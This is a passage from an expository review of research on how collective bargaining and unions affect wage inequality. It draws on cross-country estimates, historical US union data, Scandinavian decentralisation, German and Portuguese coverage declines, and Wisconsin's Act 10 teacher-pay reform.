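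The line for the United States implies that covered workers earn less than similar uncovered workers only when their predicted pay is more than 110 log points above the 25th percentile. That point is near the 98th percentile of the sample, which already excludes managers. So the common claim that unions lower pay at the top is true mostly in the sense that high earners gain less than others. Only a very small group, if any, would earn more without the agreement.

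The American figure for κ probably overstates the narrowing. Jäger and colleagues predict wages only from sex, education and experience, so the kind of selection that Card found would make the gains from coverage look too large at the bottom and too small at the top. In Card's data, correcting for this selection removed about two-thirds of the difference in gains between the least and most skilled men. If the same were true today, κ would be about 0.07 instead of 0.21, and even workers at the 98th percentile would gain from coverage. This estimate is rough because Card's sample is older and includes only men, and he groups them by somewhat different traits.

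In Germany, the error may go the other way, because the data count everyone at a workplace as covered if most of its employees are. That includes well-paid staff whose individual contracts pay more than the agreement sets, which makes pay under German agreements look less equal than it is. However, κ would probably be low even with better data, because German agreements set floors and let employers pay more.

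To check whether the results depend on comparing workers in different parts of the economy, Jäger and colleagues repeated the estimates with controls for the area and industry in which bargaining takes place and, in the United States, firm size. The coverage premium fell slightly, to 0.212 in the United States and 0.118 in Germany, but κ did not change in either country.

They put the average κ across countries at 0.13, though their 26 national estimates average closer to 0.09. Most of the estimates are positive, and Bulgaria's is the highest at 0.33. Norway's and Greece's are negative, which would mean that agreements widen pay gaps. Negative estimates deserve little weight where almost everyone is covered, because the few workers without an agreement are unlikely to be typical. In Greece, the predictions of pay without an agreement are based on just 726 people.

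### Which half of the distribution narrows

To see how these gains would change the whole wage distribution, Jäger and colleagues use two methods to calculate what wages would look like if every worker in the sample were covered. The first uses the fitted line to give each uncovered worker a covered wage. It deals only with predicted pay, so it captures only differences that come from sex, education and experience. The second, called reweighting, starts from the wages that covered workers actually earn and gives more weight to the kinds of worker who are rare among them, until the group resembles the whole workforce in predicted pay. It also captures pay differences between workers of the same sex, education and experience.

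| | 90/50 ratio now | 90/50 ratio, full coverage | 50/10 ratio now | 50/10 ratio, full coverage | Variance now | Variance, full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, predicted pay | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| United States, actual pay (reweighting) | 2.49 | 2.06 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Germany, predicted pay | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.43 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Germany, actual pay (reweighting) | 1.84 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.83 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

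In the United States, predicted pay becomes more equal in both halves of the distribution, but actual pay narrows almost entirely in the upper half. The 90th percentile rises by about 19 log points less than the median. The 10th percentile and the median rise by nearly the same percentage, so the gap between them barely changes, contrary to the usual picture of unions mainly helping the lowest paid catch up with the middle. Reweighting gives a similar result for Canada and Britain, but in Estonia and the Czech Republic both halves narrow.

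In the United States, the variance of actual pay is 0.10 lower among workers with a collective agreement than among those without one, twice the difference in the variance of predicted pay. About half of the narrowing is therefore among people of the same sex, education and experience, where one would expect standard pay rates to matter most.

In Germany, the overall wage spread hardly changes, and the two methods give different results for which half of the distribution narrows. The compression is so slight that small differences between covered and uncovered workers can change the result in either direction.

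Neither method accounts for changes in employment. If full coverage led employers to dismiss some low-paid workers or to hire different people, the resulting pay distribution would be different. Full coverage would be a large change for the United States, where 9 percent of the sample is covered. Removing all existing agreements would raise the variance of American pay only from 0.43 to 0.44, if the pay of workers without an agreement stayed the same.

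### When partial coverage widens the spread

The two-equation model can be combined with the variance formula. Let σ² be the variance of predicted pay without agreements. Among covered workers, compression reduces it to (1 − κ)²σ². If coverage does not depend on predicted pay, and agreements do not affect uncovered workers, then moving from no coverage to a share p changes the variance by

p(1 − p)β² − p[1 − (1 − κ)²]σ².

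In this formula, β is the gain for a worker with average predicted pay. The first part is the inequality the agreement creates between covered and uncovered workers. It is largest when half of the workforce is covered and is zero when everyone is. The second part is the narrowing of pay differences among covered workers, which grows steadily with coverage.

Suppose that β is 0.2, σ² is 0.13 (roughly the variance of predicted pay in the United States), and half of all workers are covered. The first part then adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.010, to the variance. If κ is 0.2, the second part subtracts 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.13, or 0.023, so the variance falls by 0.013. If κ is 0.02, the second part subtracts only 0.003, so the variance rises by 0.007.

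| Share of workers covered | Change in variance if κ = 0.2 | Change in variance if κ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.003 |
| 50% | −0.013 | +0.007 |
| 90% | −0.039 | −0.001 |
| 100% | −0.047 | −0.005 |

An agreement that raises all covered workers' pay by almost the same percentage therefore makes pay less equal overall when half the workforce is covered, even though it slightly narrows the gaps among covered workers. For the overall spread to fall, κ must exceed about 0.08 at 50 percent coverage and about 0.02 at 90 percent.

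At today's coverage, the effects are small in both countries. Covered Americans gain about 18 log points at average predicted pay, so with 9 percent coverage the formula gives a fall of about 0.002. For Germany, with 28 percent of the sample covered, it gives a rise of about 0.003. The German sample omits some covered workers, so actual coverage is above 28 percent.

The effect on the spread also depends on who is covered. If coverage is more common among people with high predicted pay, the premium goes mainly to workers who would have earned more anyway, and the spread grows by more than the formula implies. This happened among American women between the 1970s and 1993. If coverage is more common among the low-paid, the spread falls by more than the formula implies.

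### Comparing employers as well as workers

These estimates adjust for differences between workers but only slightly for differences between employers. Large firms, for instance, are more likely to be unionised, and they pay more even without a union. Some of the coverage premium may therefore come from the kind of firm that has an agreement.

*Why Do Union Jobs Pay More?* (Beauregard, Lemieux and colleagues, 2025) uses Canadian records that link workers to their employers to split each person's pay into a part for the worker and a part for the employer. The records follow people from one firm to another. If many workers get a raise when they join a particular firm and a pay cut when they leave it, the firm itself probably pays well. If a worker earns more than colleagues at every firm, the difference is attributed to the worker.

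Unionised firms pay about 15 log points more than non-union firms to workers of the same underlying earning power. Beauregard and colleagues link 40 percent of this gap to unionised firms' higher productivity per worker. They estimate that unions win the remaining 9 log points for the people they represent. This is slightly below the 10 to 15 percent that the economist H. Gregg Lewis found for the United States, which they take as their starting point. The adjustment for productivity could be too large or too small, since a union may itself change how much a firm produces.

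Worker selection explains less of the union wage advantage than differences between employers do. In a chart in NBER's *Unpacking the Union Wage Premium*, employers account for about 8.5 log points of the advantage and workers for 1 to 2.5. The employer part is about the same at firms that always had a union as at firms that gained or lost one.

The Canadian data also show pay compression after researchers allow for lasting differences between workers that surveys would miss. Jäger and colleagues report from this research that personal differences affect pay less in unionised firms. In one version of the analysis, Beauregard and colleagues let unions change how much a worker's own earning power affects pay, and the estimated union effect grows from 9 to 11 log points.

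### Close union elections

American unions usually gain recognition by majority vote, so researchers can also compare workplaces where a union barely won with those where it barely lost. If luck decides such close votes, the two groups should have been alike before the vote, and later differences between them show the union's effect.

DiNardo and Lee used this method in 2004 and found that winning recognition had almost no effect on wages. In *What Do Unions Do?*, a blog post reviewing this research, Decker points out that workplaces on either side of the line may differ after all. The economist Brigham Frandsen corrected for this and still found no gain in wages. Newly unionised firms also employed fewer people, paid less and were more likely to close. Average pay can fall even when no one's wage is cut, for example if newcomers replace experienced staff who leave. Pay at the workplace might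 then become more equal without anyone getting a raise.

These results are hard to reconcile with a premium of 23 log points, but they apply to an unusual group of unions. As Decker notes, a union that workers expected to do a lot for them would probably win by a wide margin, so the unions in close elections are those whose prospects were doubtful. Decker cites Lee and Mas, who found that a firm's share price fell much more after a union won easily than after it won narrowly. New unions also still have to negotiate a first contract, while many workers in household surveys have agreements that their unions built up over decades.

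Even if the average effect were zero, the spread could still change a lot, as in the invented firm in the first section. An earlier paper by Frandsen studied how elections affect the distribution of earnings, and Jäger and colleagues cite it in support of the median-voter explanation for compression.

### Evidence on the whole distribution

Canadian universities provide a more direct test of how unionisation affects the spread of pay. The American Economic Association describes a study by Baker, Halberstam and colleagues that used official salary records for full-time academics from 1970 to 2022. Because faculties unionised in different years, the researchers could compare the change in pay at each newly unionised university with the change at universities whose status stayed the same at that time. Using official records also avoided errors in self-reported union status. Average salaries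 rose after unionisation, mostly because of gains in the lower half of the distribution, while salaries at the top changed little.

As in Card's corrected figures and the American estimates of Jäger and colleagues, the best-paid academics gained less than others but did not clearly lose. The narrowing occurred in a different part of the pay distribution, however, with academics in the lower half catching up with those in the middle. Academics are also a highly educated group with similar jobs, and their employers cannot easily move or close.

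The growth of public-sector unions in the United States gives weaker evidence of the same kind. Between 1973–74 and 1993, union membership among men fell from 31 to 15 percent in the private sector but rose from 29 to 39 percent in the public sector. Among women in the public sector, it doubled to 37 percent. Many observers attribute this growth to laws that made it easier for public employees to organise. If they are right, public-sector membership did not grow because of the shifts in labour demand that may have both widened pay inequality and weakened private-sector unions. Card concludes that unionisation substantially slowed the growth of pay inequality in the public sector.

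Any single estimate of β or κ also hides large differences between unions. *What Do (Thousands of) Unions Do?* (Derenoncourt, Gerard and colleagues) estimated separate pay premiums for more than 4,800 Brazilian unions by following workers who moved between employers that bargain with different unions. The standard deviation of these premiums was 6 to 7 percent, so two workers with similar skills could earn noticeably different amounts because different unions represented them. Unions that went on strike, signed agreements, faced internal competition or had skilled leaders won higher pay.

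The unions with the highest premiums also narrowed pay gaps the most. Similarly, κ tends to be larger in countries where β is larger. This fits the earlier example, in which a stronger union could get C as much as C would earn alone and still raise A's pay more. Workers with the least effective unions may therefore get neither much higher pay nor much narrower gaps. According to Jäger and colleagues, workers' sorting between Brazilian unions offsets part of the narrowing those unions achieve.

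## Comparing countries and decades

Comparisons between workers in the same economy take the rest of that economy as given, including the pay of workers without union representation. Economists compare decades, regions and countries to learn what happens when collective bargaining grows or shrinks everywhere at once. These comparisons can capture effects beyond union members, but they also pick up whatever else was changing at the time.

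### Who joined American unions after 1936

Income inequality in the United States fell sharply between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s, stayed low for some decades and then rose again. Union membership followed roughly the opposite path. Official surveys did not record union membership until 1973, when unions were already in decline, so economists knew little about who had joined while unions were growing.

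Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, filled this gap with old opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, which had often asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. They combined more than 500 surveys from 1936 to 1986, with about 980,000 respondents, and used official data for later years. The early polls reached few Black Southerners and too many educated people because George Gallup wanted to sample voters. His interviewers also preferred to work in nicer areas. Farber and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the census, and their main results also hold without the weights.

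Households with a union member had 10 to 20 log points more income than similar households without one, and this gap hardly changed over nine decades. But the kind of people who belonged to unions changed a great deal. Around 1940, people were 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to live in a union household for each extra year of schooling they had. By 1960 the figure was about 5 points, and by 2000 it was zero. In the 1960s, white people were also about 10 points less likely than others in the same state to live in a union household.

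Less educated households also gained more from membership, with the premium falling by roughly 4 log points for each additional year of schooling. So at their peak, unions were most common among the people whose incomes they raised most. Incomes also varied less among union households than among similar non-union households in every year that Farber and colleagues could measure.

They estimated the effect on inequality in three ways. The first calculates what incomes would have been if union households had earned the same as similar non-union ones. The second relates national inequality to union membership from year to year, allowing for the supply of graduates and gradual trends. The third compares states to see whether inequality fell more where membership grew more. This removes the effect of anything that affected all states equally, such as a new technology that every state could use.

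| Method | Share of the 1936–68 fall in the Gini coefficient due to unions | Share of the 1968–2014 rise due to their decline |
|---|---|---|
| Union households against similar households | 24% | 10% |
| The whole country over time | 35% | 21% |
| States over time | 14–17% | 12–15% |

By all three methods, unions account for a real but minor part of both changes. By the first method, they explain 80 percent of the narrowing between the 10th percentile and the median from 1936 to 1968, but only 18 percent of the narrowing between the median and the 90th percentile. In the recent American data from the previous section, agreements narrow pay almost entirely in the upper half. The first result is for household income and the second is for individual pay, but the shift from the lower half to the upper half is also what one would expect if unions once drew in less educated workers and no longer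 do.

### The Wagner Act and the War Labor Board

None of these methods rules out a third factor that both strengthened unions and reduced inequality. Farber and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, meaning something that affected inequality only by changing union membership, and chose two federal policies. The Wagner Act of 1935, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1937, gave most private-sector workers a legal right to organise. During the Second World War, the National War Labor Board promoted unions at firms with defence contracts, where unions could enrol new employees by default and collect dues directly from their pay. Almost all the growth in American union membership in the twentieth century took place in these two short periods.

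The policies were national but affected some states more than others. To measure each state's exposure to the first policy, Farber and colleagues counted the new union members per head gained through official elections and large strikes for recognition between 1935 and 1938. For the second, they used the value of defence contracts per head from 1940 to 1945. They then compared changes in inequality from 1929 to 1938 and from 1938 to 1947, so that no start or end year fell when the government controlled wages.

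In states with higher values on these measures, union membership grew more and inequality fell more. With both policies combined, a rise of 10 percentage points in union membership lowers the top tenth's share of income by 6.2 points. This effect is very large, because that share averaged about 37 percent over the whole period.

The Second World War could have reduced inequality without unions, for instance by creating factory jobs for unskilled workers. The Korean War helps test this, because largely the same states received defence contracts, but this time the government did not require contractors to accept unions. States with more contracts saw no greater change in union membership or inequality. The states that had produced most in the Second World War also did not keep a larger share of their workers in manufacturing afterwards.

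Another doubt is that the states where unions gained most after 1935 had been more prone to strikes since at least 1914, so they already differed from the rest. Farber and colleagues reply that the earlier strikes mostly failed, and that membership grew only once federal policy supported it. The New Deal also brought many other reforms in the same years. The Wagner Act measure alone gives a smaller effect of 2.9 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero, so the combined result depends heavily on the war measure.

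The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. When Farber and colleagues compare states over the whole period from 1937 to 2014, the same rise in membership lowers the top tenth's share by about 0.4 points, roughly a fifteenth of that estimate. They suggest that unions had unusually large effects in the 1930s and 1940s because they organised the biggest employers, such as General Motors and U.S. Steel, and many of the most disadvantaged workers. They may be right, but the gap would also appear if the instrument had picked up other effects of the New Deal or the war. They do not regard the larger estimate as definitive on its own and warn against applying it to other periods.

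### Sweden's national bargain and its end

In Sweden, the level at which unions bargained changed while coverage stayed high. The unions used the national pay talks that began in the 1950s to pursue solidaristic pay. This meant equal pay for the same work, regardless of a firm's profits, and later, smaller pay gaps between different kinds of work.

Some employers had reasons to support this. As Jäger and colleagues recount, national bargaining let unions narrow pay differences while exporting firms stayed competitive. Workers at the most productive firms accepted the national rate, though they might have won more by themselves. The union confederation's economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, also favoured a uniform wage because it would drive out firms that could not afford it, and government programmes would help their workers move to better firms.

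The arrangement depended on high earners accepting less than they could get elsewhere, and many came to resist it. Some moved to more militant unions that wanted to restore the old pay differences between occupations. In 1982 Sweden abandoned the rule against striking while a central agreement was in force, and the metalworkers made their separate agreement the next year. The episode resembles the model in which skilled workers leave a union once their alternatives improve, except that an employers' association also left the national talks.

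Denmark moved from national to industry bargaining in 1987 and gave firms a larger role from 1993. Pay became considerably more unequal in both countries. Jäger and colleagues cite research linking decentralisation to larger pay gaps between firms, higher returns to skill and larger earnings losses for people who lost their jobs. The timing alone does not prove that decentralisation was the cause. New technology was raising demand for skilled workers in the same years, which could have both widened pay differences and led to the end of national bargaining.

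### Following Danish workers through the change

Denmark provides a closer test because different groups of workers changed systems at different times. *Wage Dispersion and Decentralization of Wage Bargaining* (Dahl, le Maire and Munch, 2011) studies private-sector pay from 1992 to 2001. Under the most centralised system, the standard rate, a sector agreement fixed the actual wage. Under two-tiered bargaining, the sector agreement set a floor and local negotiations added to it. Under firm-level bargaining, the sector agreement contained no wage rate. Between 1989 and 2004, the standard rate's share of workers fell from 34 to 16 percent, while the share with firm-level bargaining rose from 4 to 22 percent.

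Dahl and colleagues used detailed industry and occupation codes to sort about 250,000 workers into 36 bargaining groups. When a group changed systems, they compared its members' pay before and after the change, while each member stayed at the same workplace. Like Card's study of men who moved into or out of union jobs, this method removes lasting differences between workers, but it leaves out people who switched jobs to earn more. Firm-level bargaining raised average pay by 4.7 percent compared with the standard rate. A simple comparison of workers under the two systems gives 6.1 percent, so part of that gap came from differences between the workers. There was no increase in the first year, but it reached 5.8 percent from the fourth year on.

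They then estimated the effect at different points in the pay distribution, ranking each worker against others with the same education, experience and other recorded traits. For this step they had to approximate the lasting differences between workers, using each person's average characteristics over their time in the job.

| Position among similar workers | Effect of firm-level bargaining, log points |
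|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3.3 |
| 10th | 3.9 |
| 25th | 5.5 |
| 50th | 6.0 |
| 75th | 5.5 |
| 90th | 6.2 |
| 95th | 7.2 |

Pay rose throughout the range, but by more than twice as much at the top as at the bottom. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles grew by 3.9 log points, of which 2.7 came from the lower half. The change in the upper half could be due to chance. The clearest result of decentralisation in Denmark was therefore that the lowest-paid fell further behind the middle.

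Differences between groups of workers widened too. Unskilled workers gained 3.6 percent, and those with a long higher education gained 8.7 percent. People with at least ten years of experience gained about 5 percent, while those with less than three years earned 7.4 percent less than they would have under the standard rate.

Two-tiered bargaining had no measurable effect on average pay or its spread, so local negotiation seems to have made little difference as long as a sector floor remained. No group moved directly from the standard rate to firm-level bargaining, and nearly all the workers who came under firm-level bargaining had previously had a floor, so the Danish results are best read as showing what happened when the floor disappeared. Firm-level bargaining in Denmark was still collective, so the results do not show what would happen if each worker bargained alone.

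The groups did not change systems at random. Employers wanted more flexible pay because of new technology and foreign competition, both of which could have widened pay differences even without the change. Groups that kept the standard rate mostly did routine work, such as transport and warehousing, where employers have less reason to pay people differently. Dahl and colleagues control for industry-wide changes in each year. They also note that many groups changed systems after mergers between employers' organisations or between unions, over which individual firms and workers had little influence.

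Evidence from other countries is less consistent. *Firm-level bargaining and within-firm wage inequality* (2025) compares pay differences inside firms in Belgium, Czechia, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2018. The difference in inequality within firms between those with their own agreements and those that follow only central ones varies considerably between and within these countries, with no common trend over time. The survey did not follow the same workers from year to year, so it provides weaker evidence of causation than the Danish records. The comparison also leaves out pay gaps between firms, which firm-level agreements tend to widen.

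### Germany and Portugal lose coverage

In Germany, coverage fell from about 70 percent in the 1990s to around 40 percent, with little government involvement. Employers left their associations, never joined, or chose a new kind of membership that did not bind them to the pay agreement. Others outsourced cleaning, catering and security to firms with cheaper agreements or none.

Dustmann, Ludsteck and Schönberg (2009) calculated how much less pay inequality would have grown between 1995 and 2004 if coverage had not fallen. By their estimate, as reported by Jäger and colleagues, the decline in coverage accounted for a little over a quarter of the increase in the lower half of the distribution and only about a tenth in the upper half.

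An agreement that raises all covered workers' pay by nearly the same percentage, as German agreements have been found to do, still reduces the overall spread of pay if it covers people who would otherwise be badly paid. When their employers leave the agreement, these workers lose the premium and fall behind. Card, Heining and Kline (2013) found that as pay inequality grew, so did the share of workplaces that had opted out of collective bargaining and paid low wages.

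The estimate could be too high if struggling firms were the most likely to leave, since they might have paid less even with an agreement. It could also be too low if the decline in coverage held down pay at firms that had never had an agreement. A growing share of uncovered German firms say they use the sector agreement as a guide to pay.

Portugal's change was more abrupt. Until 2011, the labour ministry almost always extended sector agreements to firms that had not signed them. During the sovereign debt crisis, it temporarily froze extensions, then tightened the conditions for them. Hijzen and Martins (2020) compared otherwise similar agreements on either side of the freeze. As Jäger and colleagues report, extensions narrowed pay differences by raising wages mainly at the bottom, but also reduced employment, again mainly at the bottom.

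This is stronger evidence of cause than the German calculation because so much depended on timing. But it comes from a deep recession, when firms with falling sales could least afford to pay more, so the job losses might be smaller in normal times. Part of the measured narrowing may also have occurred because low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the wage figures.

### The costs of one wage for everyone

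Uniform pay is most likely to reduce employment where workers' output differs most. Suppose an hour of a certain job is worth 20 euros to an employer in northern Italy and 15 euros to one in the south. Regional agreements might set wages of 16 and 12 euros. A national wage of 16 euros would close the pay gap, but southern employers would lose a euro on every hour and stop hiring for that job.

Boeri, Ichino and colleagues (2021) compared Italy's national wage agreements with Germany's regional ones, which firms can avoid. According to Jäger and colleagues, pay was much more equal across regions in Italy than in Germany, but this was offset by distortions in employment. Workers in southern Italy who have jobs benefit from the uniform wage, while others there have trouble finding work.

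Italy also tried equal raises for everyone. Under the *scala mobile* ("sliding scale"), which unions and employers greatly extended in 1975, each rise in the cost of living gave all workers the same increase in lire. If one worker earns 400,000 lire a month and another 800,000, a raise of 100,000 for both cuts the ratio between their wages from 2 to 1.8. High inflation therefore narrowed pay differences quickly without new negotiations. Inequality began to rise in the mid-1980s, as inflation fell and reforms weakened the system, which ended in 1992.

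Whether a uniform wage does lasting harm depends partly on where displaced workers go. Rehn and Meidner expected them to move to more productive firms. Bassier (2022) found a similar shift in South Africa, where the government can extend sector agreements to all firms in an area. Higher negotiated wages reduced employment at small firms, but larger firms hired enough workers to offset the loss. In southern Italy, where productivity is low across the whole region, displaced workers may have no better employer nearby.

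Farber and colleagues found no sign that unions slowed growth in American states. Income per head did not fall where union membership rose, and their estimates rule out even small negative effects. But American unions bargained with single employers or workplaces, so they did not impose one wage on regions with very different productivity.

### Why direct effects explain so little

Jäger and colleagues calculated that little of the link between high coverage and equal pay comes from agreements changing the pay of the workers they cover.

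The variance of log wages is 0.43 in the United States, where collective agreements cover 9 percent of the sample, and 0.21 in Germany, where they cover 28 percent. If American coverage rose to the German level and American agreements kept their present effects, the formula from the first section gives a variance of about 0.42, which would close around a twentieth of the gap. Even full coverage would lower American variance only to 0.33, still well above the German figure.

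One possible explanation is spillovers, the effects of agreements on the pay of workers they do not cover. Spillovers can reduce inequality. Non-union firms may raise low pay to keep staff from organising or leaving for union jobs. Agreements may also influence what people regard as fair pay. Unions campaign for minimum wages and other laws that apply to everyone, and they may restrain executives' pay. But spillovers can also increase inequality. If high wages lead union employers to hire fewer people, more workers compete for non-union jobs, which pushes non-union pay down.

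Even small spillovers could matter a great deal where few workers are covered. Existing American agreements directly lower the overall variance by only about 0.01. Since 91 percent of the sample has no agreement, spillovers that changed the variance among these workers by 0.01 would change the overall variance by nearly as much.

### Why spillovers are hard to measure

Ordinary comparisons of covered and uncovered workers cannot detect spillovers. Suppose everyone in a town would earn 20 dollars an hour without a union. A union raises its members' pay to 24 dollars, and nervous employers elsewhere in town raise theirs to 22. The comparison shows a gain of 2 dollars for members and none for anyone else, when the true gains are 4 dollars for members and 2 for the other workers.

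To measure a union's full effect, researchers need a similar town that the union has not influenced. Such towns are hard to find, because workers and firms move between towns and national laws apply everywhere. In a country where collective agreements cover nearly everyone, there may be no suitable comparison group. Researchers can compare places with more and less union membership, but these usually differ in other ways too.

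Existing estimates of the size of spillovers differ. Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021) found that spillovers roughly double the effect of American unions on wage inequality. That effect is so small that doubling it would still leave most of the difference between the United States and Germany unexplained. Bassier found that negotiated increases in South Africa also raised wages at firms outside the agreements. This shows that spillovers can be positive, but it does not show how they change the overall spread of wages.

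Farber and colleagues obtained a much larger figure from the American national data. A rise of 10 percentage points in union membership goes with a fall of about 0.03 in the Gini coefficient of household income, but only about 0.005 of this comes from the incomes of union households. If the whole relationship were causal, about five-sixths of it would come from effects on other households. Farber and colleagues suspect that the 0.005 estimate is too low, partly because it does not account for industry or occupation.

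Their comparison of states suggests the opposite. It should include spillovers within each state, yet it attributes less of the mid-century fall in inequality to unions than the calculation that leaves spillovers out. Spillovers within states may have been small, or they may have worked mainly through national politics and large companies, which a comparison of states would miss. Alternatively, the national figures may attribute changes to unions that had other causes.

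### Politics and technology as rival explanations

Governments that support collective bargaining may also tax high incomes heavily, raise minimum wages and spend more on education, so high coverage and low inequality could occur together even if agreements did little to reduce inequality. Technology could also produce this correlation if it both widens pay differences and draws skilled workers out of unions, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Inequality could also be the cause rather than the effect, since Biasi and colleagues found signs that it weakens unions.

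The effect of unions is hard to separate from that of politics, because unions help elect governments and press them for higher minimum wages and taxes on the rich. Holding these policies constant removes a rival explanation, but may also remove part of what unions achieve. Farber and colleagues estimated the relationship both with and without such controls, using American national data. Union membership 10 percentage points higher was associated with a Gini coefficient 0.017 lower, and 0.016 lower once they added the minimum wage, the top tax rate and unemployment. This counts against these particular policies explaining the American pattern, though other political changes still might.

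A comparison of some two dozen countries cannot settle whether collective bargaining narrows the spread of wages, because the countries differ in too many other ways. Sudden changes within one country make it easier to rule out technology and education as causes, since both usually change slowly. The share of American households with a union member roughly doubled between 1941 and 1945, and inequality fell sharply in the same decade. Technology and schooling probably changed too slowly to explain both, but the war might explain them.

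## Reforms that replaced collective pay scales with individual contracts

When Denmark moved away from national wage rates, unions kept bargaining at the level of the firm. Wisconsin's 2011 reform of teachers' pay, known as Act 10, went further by letting each school district settle pay with individual teachers. Most teachers kept the same jobs and employers, so economists can compare collective and individual pay more directly there than in most other places.

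### From a pay scale to individual salaries

American school districts usually pay teachers using a grid called a "steps and lanes" schedule. Each row, or step, is a number of years of experience, and each column, or lane, is a level of education. Two teachers in the same cell earn the same base salary, regardless of how well they teach or what another school might offer them.

Until 2011, Wisconsin's districts negotiated these schedules with local unions. Act 10 confined negotiations to base pay, which could rise no faster than inflation, and left districts free to decide the rest without the union. Biasi (2018), in *The Labor Market for Teachers Under Different Pay Schemes*, used 2015 staff handbooks to see what 224 districts did with this freedom. In 122 of them, the handbook still contained a schedule and mentioned no rewards for performance. Biasi calls these seniority-pay districts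 and the other 102 flexible-pay districts.

Appleton adopted flexible pay, while Oshkosh, in the same commuting area, kept its salary schedule. The table shows the salary range in each for teachers with a master's degree and four years of experience.

| | 2010 | After Act 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Appleton (flexible pay) | $46,500 to $49,000 | $44,000 to $68,000 |
| Oshkosh (seniority pay) | $42,000 to $49,000 | $39,000 to $43,000 |

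### Which pay gaps widened

Most districts changed much less than Appleton. Biasi measured the spread of pay among teachers with the same experience and education in the same district, dividing the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles by their sum. After Act 10, this ratio rose by about 0.003 more in flexible-pay districts than in seniority-pay districts. On a salary of $52,000, that adds about $300 to the gap between the two percentiles.

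The change was much larger for early-career teachers in some districts. In Green Bay, a flexible-pay district, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay for teachers with a master's degree and five or six years of experience grew from $5,962 to $13,127. In Racine, which kept its salary schedule, the same gap fell from $10,308 to $7,923. Among the most experienced teachers, the spread of pay was about the same in both districts.

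Other pay gaps narrowed after the reform. In *The Political Consequences of Controversial Education Reform*, Biasi and Sandholtz (2025) find that pay rose less steeply with experience. Younger and less qualified teachers earned more on average than they would have under the old rules, and older, more experienced ones earned less. Biasi summarizes her research in Education Next's *Wisconsin's Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets* and reports that flexible pay lowered salaries by 7.5 percent among teachers old enough to retire.

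Individual pay can therefore widen the gaps between similar people and still reduce the overall spread. Suppose that under a pay schedule, two new teachers earn $40,000 each and two veterans earn $60,000 each. After the schedule ends, the new teachers earn $40,000 and $48,000, and the veterans earn $52,000 and $60,000. Teachers with the same experience now earn different amounts, but the standard deviation of all four salaries falls from $10,000 to about $7,200. Biasi's measure of spread compares only teachers with the same experience and education, so it captures the wider gaps between similar teachers but not the narrower gap between new teachers and veterans.

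### How old agreements reveal the effect

Besides ending pay schedules, Act 10 required teachers to put 5.8 percent of their wages towards their pensions and pay 12.6 percent of their health insurance premiums. They had previously paid nothing for either. The Act also weakened unions through its rules on dues and yearly votes, and the state cut its aid to districts. A comparison of pay before and after 2011 would mix the effects of all these changes.

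Biasi and Sarsons (2020), in *Flexible Wages, Bargaining, and the Gender Gap*, use the fact that existing union agreements stayed in force until they expired. Agreements ended in 2011 in about three-quarters of districts, in 2012 in another 18 percent, and in 2013 in 7 percent. The districts with later expiry dates employed about half of all teachers because they included the two largest, Madison and Milwaukee. Districts had negotiated on different calendars for years, which makes the original expiry dates close to random.

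Suppose one district's agreement ends in 2011 and another's in 2013, and both pay similar men and women equally at the start. If women in the first district earn 0.4 percent less than similar men by 2013, while pay in the second is still equal, the estimated effect is 0.4 percent. A statewide change that affected men's and women's pay differently would have shown up in the second district too.

This method has three weaknesses. About 23 percent of districts extended their agreements by a year or two, often to gain time to design a new pay system, and that choice was not random. Biasi and Sarsons get similar results when they ignore the extensions. They also found expiry or extension dates for only 211 of 428 districts, though these employed 78 percent of teachers. They assumed that the other districts' agreements ended in 2011, and their main results hold when they exclude those districts.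 From 2014 on, almost no district still had an old agreement, so the estimates for those years depend mainly on comparing women with men in the same districts.

The different expiry dates help separate the effects of individual pay from those of changes that began everywhere at once, such as the new pension contributions. For example, the share of eligible teachers who retired rose from 15 to 34 percent after Act 10. Biasi attributes about 45 percent of this rise to the new contributions, which reduced take-home pay, and 55 percent to the lower salaries and pensions that resulted from flexible pay.

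Individual pay and the loss of union power both arrived when an agreement ended, so the dates cannot be used to separate their effects. Comparing flexible-pay districts with seniority-pay districts is more useful, because unions in both lost the same legal rights. But districts chose their own pay systems, and those that chose flexible pay already paid higher salaries and taught fewer poor pupils. Biasi found that the two groups had followed similar trends before 2011, and that the differences in salaries and pupil poverty did not change afterwards.

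### Men and women with the same credentials

Before Act 10, women earned 0.9 percent less than men on average, but experience, qualifications and teaching assignment accounted for the whole difference. Two years after an agreement ended, women earned 0.4 percent less than men who matched them on all three. After five years the gap was 1 percent, or about $540 a year. By then, adjusting for the same factors, men's salaries had risen 0.7 percent from the year before the agreement ended and women's had fallen 0.3 percent. In a second calculation, Biasi and Sarsons estimate the fifth-year gap at 0.8 percent.

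| Group of teachers | Gap between men and women after five years |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0% |
| Six years of seniority or less | 1.5% |
| More than 21 years of seniority | 0.7% |
| Male principal | 0.7% |
| Female principal | No clear gap |
| Male superintendent | 0.8% |
| Female superintendent | No clear gap |
| Flexible-pay districts | 0.6% |
| Seniority-pay districts | 1.2% |

These estimates use different sets of schools and teachers, so they do not average to the overall figure. A principal runs a school and assesses its teachers, while a superintendent runs the district and has the final say on pay. Schools and districts with female leaders may differ from others in ways that also affect the gap, although Biasi and Sarsons found no difference in teacher quality or turnover. They described the gap under female leaders as absent in the earlier paper, but more cautiously as smaller in the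 abstract of the published version, Biasi and Sarsons (2022).

The gap in seniority-pay districts is surprising, since a fixed schedule should treat men and women alike. (The difference between the two kinds of district could be due to chance.) Biasi and Sarsons found that men in seniority-pay districts were given higher-paying places on the schedule than women with the same experience and education. When they allowed for this, the gap in those districts disappeared. Unions had previously made sure districts placed everyone by the same rules, so a published pay scale did not keep pay equal once individuals could bargain over their place on it.

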